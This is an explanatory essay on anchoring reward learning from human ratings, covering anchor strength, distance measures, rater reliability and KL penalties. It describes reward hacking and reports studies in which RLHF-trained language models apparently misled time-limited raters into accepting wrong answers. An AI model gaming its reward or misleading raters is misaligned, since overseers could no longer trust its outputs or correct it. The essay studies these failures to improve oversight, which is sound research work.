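HumanDiffusion measures straight-line distance on a two-dimensional map. With images, this distance can fail to match how different two images look. Moving a fine black-and-white checkerboard by one pixel changes every pixel, though it looks the same to a viewer. A plain grey image is half as far from the original as the moved checkerboard is.

*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* uses the idea that real data lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images to explain part of the difficulty. A straight line between two real images usually leaves that surface. The midpoint between two portraits, for example, is a double exposure. The log-gradient isn't defined off the surface, and training on small photographs fluctuated until the researchers added noise too faint to see.

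Image generators that learn to remove noise use straight arrows from noisy copies to originals, and they work well. They average over many possible originals and take many small steps as the noise decreases, advantages that a single long arrow from a terrible image to one photograph lacks.

Another option is to measure distance in the features a trained network extracts from an image. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) uses an image-recognition network in this way to test whether two generated images have the same general content. An anchor based on such features would avoid the checkerboard problem, but it would work only if the network extracted sensible features from very poor images.

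Text has no straight-line distance, and shared wording is an unreliable guide to shared meaning. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" differ by one word, while two paraphrases may have no words in common. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory needs a distance between answers, which is hard to define for language models, and suggest using the model's internal representations to measure it. Supervised training and KL penalties don't need a distance because they work with the probabilities of answers.

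### Choosing the strength

If an anchor is too weak, samples in the floor region still wander at random. If it is too strong, the model loses the wide range of acceptable outputs that human ratings were supposed to reveal. On the example hill from earlier, acceptable sounds have a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1 for the recordings. Setting b to −0.5 reduces the samples' standard deviation to 1.0. At b = −5 it is about 0.4, so the samples are less varied than the recordings. This happens because HumanDiffusion's wide blur makes the anchor pull samples towards the average recording, and a very strong pull keeps nearly all of them close to it.

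A KL penalty or data loss can't produce the wider range on this hill at any strength. The best policy is the recordings' distribution multiplied by exp(reward/τ). If the reward is log D, its standard deviation is 0.89 for τ = 1 and 0.71 for τ = 0.25. Strengthening the anchor raises this towards 1, but never to 2, because the reward is highest where recordings are already most common. HumanDiffusion can reach beyond the recordings because its anchor has little effect where acceptability is high.

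He and colleagues illustrate both errors with a small diffusion model trained on several clusters of points. A strong KL penalty kept the model from increasing its reward, and a weak one led to severe mode collapse. Encouraging diversity helped the model find all the high-reward clusters, including one that was rare under the reference, so the right penalty alone may not be enough.

HumanDiffusion collects all its ratings before adding the anchor, so b is fairly easy to tune. A developer can refit the network with a new b without collecting more ratings. One approach is to start with a weak anchor and strengthen it until the samples stop spreading as the sampler runs longer, then ask listeners to rate samples from that setting and a few stronger ones.

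For methods that keep training against a reward, Ye and colleagues suggest warning signs that the anchor is too weak. They found that when a model's loss on the data rose by more than 10%, its outputs mostly showed reward hacking. A steep rise in reward or a sharp fall in its standard deviation may also be a sign, but they say they haven't found a reliable automatic test.

### Anchoring only where ratings are uninformative

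HumanDiffusion adds its anchor term at every scattered point, even where listeners' ratings already give a clear direction. A developer could instead add it only where the ratings are uninformative, much as GARDO penalises only images whose rewards look suspicious. To identify these places, the developer would have to look for low acceptability as well as a slope near zero, since the slope is also zero where acceptability peaks.

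HumanDiffusion already collects enough ratings for such a test. Suppose the difference between a listener's two ratings has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 20 pairs per point, the estimated slope would have an error of about 0.03. On the example hill, perfect ratings would give slopes with magnitudes of about 0.16 at x = 1, 0.07 at x = 5 and 0.03 at x = 6. If the anchor were applied wherever the slope was less than twice its error, it would start between x = 5 and x = 6. Fading it in would avoid a jump in the gradient.

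Developers could also ask raters how sure they are. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), members of the public tried to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their accuracy was about 30% when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7 and 82% when they rated it at 7. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found an AI model's confidence similarly useful in fact-checking. The model was more accurate than people when its confidence was high, but less accurate otherwise.

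Asking people to explain their choices may be a less useful test of their preferences than repeating the comparison. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many justified the choice they hadn't made. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of a real preference, though the result doesn't show that the original choices were random.

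A reward model's accuracy can also hide uninformative ratings. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving once about 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Pairs of terrible outputs probably have small gaps.

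### When raters are confidently wrong

All these tests check for weak or inconsistent ratings. But raters judging a long argument or a complicated program may confidently agree on the wrong answer, in which case the learned surface slopes clearly in the wrong direction.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Before the model was trained with a reward model, people accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers tested. Afterwards they accepted 65–70%, although the model's accuracy had barely improved.

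Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this increase. The reward model judged answers without seeing the passage, and the policy usually saw too little of it to find the right answer. When they fixed these bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they didn't repeat the human study. The increase is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. But the dispute doesn't affect the 41–47% measured before that training, which shows how often people with little time can miss errors.

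More time and expertise don't always solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people could research a language model's answers online, and they became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts caught only 44% of the errors planted in an AI system's evaluations of teaching videos.

Training on preferences may also make errors harder to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning helps raters judge its answers. AI raters judged answers to school maths problems first without the reasoning and then with it. For one small model, seeing the reasoning led the raters to reject 72% of the wrong answers they had first accepted. After the model was trained on preferences, this fell to 60%. In a separate check, 19 students judged answers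 with 84% accuracy when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the reasoning.

An anchor can limit the damage from misleading ratings but can't correct them. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 80% of the time and a persuasive wrong one 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the wrong one. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the wrong answer's reward is 0.41 higher. Collecting more ratings only makes this estimate more precise. The formula for the best policy gives the following results.

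| Strength of KL penalty τ | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Extremely strong | 80% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 6% |

A strong anchor keeps the policy near the reference's 80%, but no anchor, however strong, can raise it above that. Improving further requires a person or system that can tell which answer is correct. Trusted examples would help, but nobody has correct answers to unsolved problems. A model can learn from old proofs what a proof looks like, but not whether a new one is valid.

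The missing judgement has to come from another source. Zhu and colleagues found that information from other attempts at the same problem or from outside fact-checking helped raters catch errors, but rewording explanations did not. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which one step flags possible errors in a mathematical solution and another checks whether they are real, so experts spend less time on invalid solutions.

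A computer can completely check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) considers such checks alongside human reviews and follow-up work on a set of AI-generated results. It reports no confirmed substantive error in the main results, but it doesn't rule out unresolved gaps or claim that people have reconstructed every informal proof. Human reconstruction still matters because a formal check covers only the statement someone encoded. Most outputs that people rate, such as advice or essays, have no equivalent check.

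### Natural but harmful outputs

HumanDiffusion's listeners judge only naturalness. A cloned voice that asks for a bank password can sound natural and be close to real recordings. Anchoring to real data might make some outputs more dangerous. If a model produces garbled instructions for making a poison, moving them towards well-written text could make them usable.

Removing harmful examples from the data may not be enough to prevent dangerous answers. The forward KL barely penalises a policy that gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, as with the occasional broken videos earlier. A safe dose and a fatal one may differ by a single digit, so a reference model could assign them almost the same probability.

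Raters need to judge harm separately from naturalness, and developers need to decide how to combine the two judgements. HumanACGAN added the gradients for naturalness and vowel identity, but if naturalness were added to safety, a dangerous answer could score well by being very fluent. Requiring every output to meet a minimum standard of safety would prevent this, provided raters can recognise the danger.
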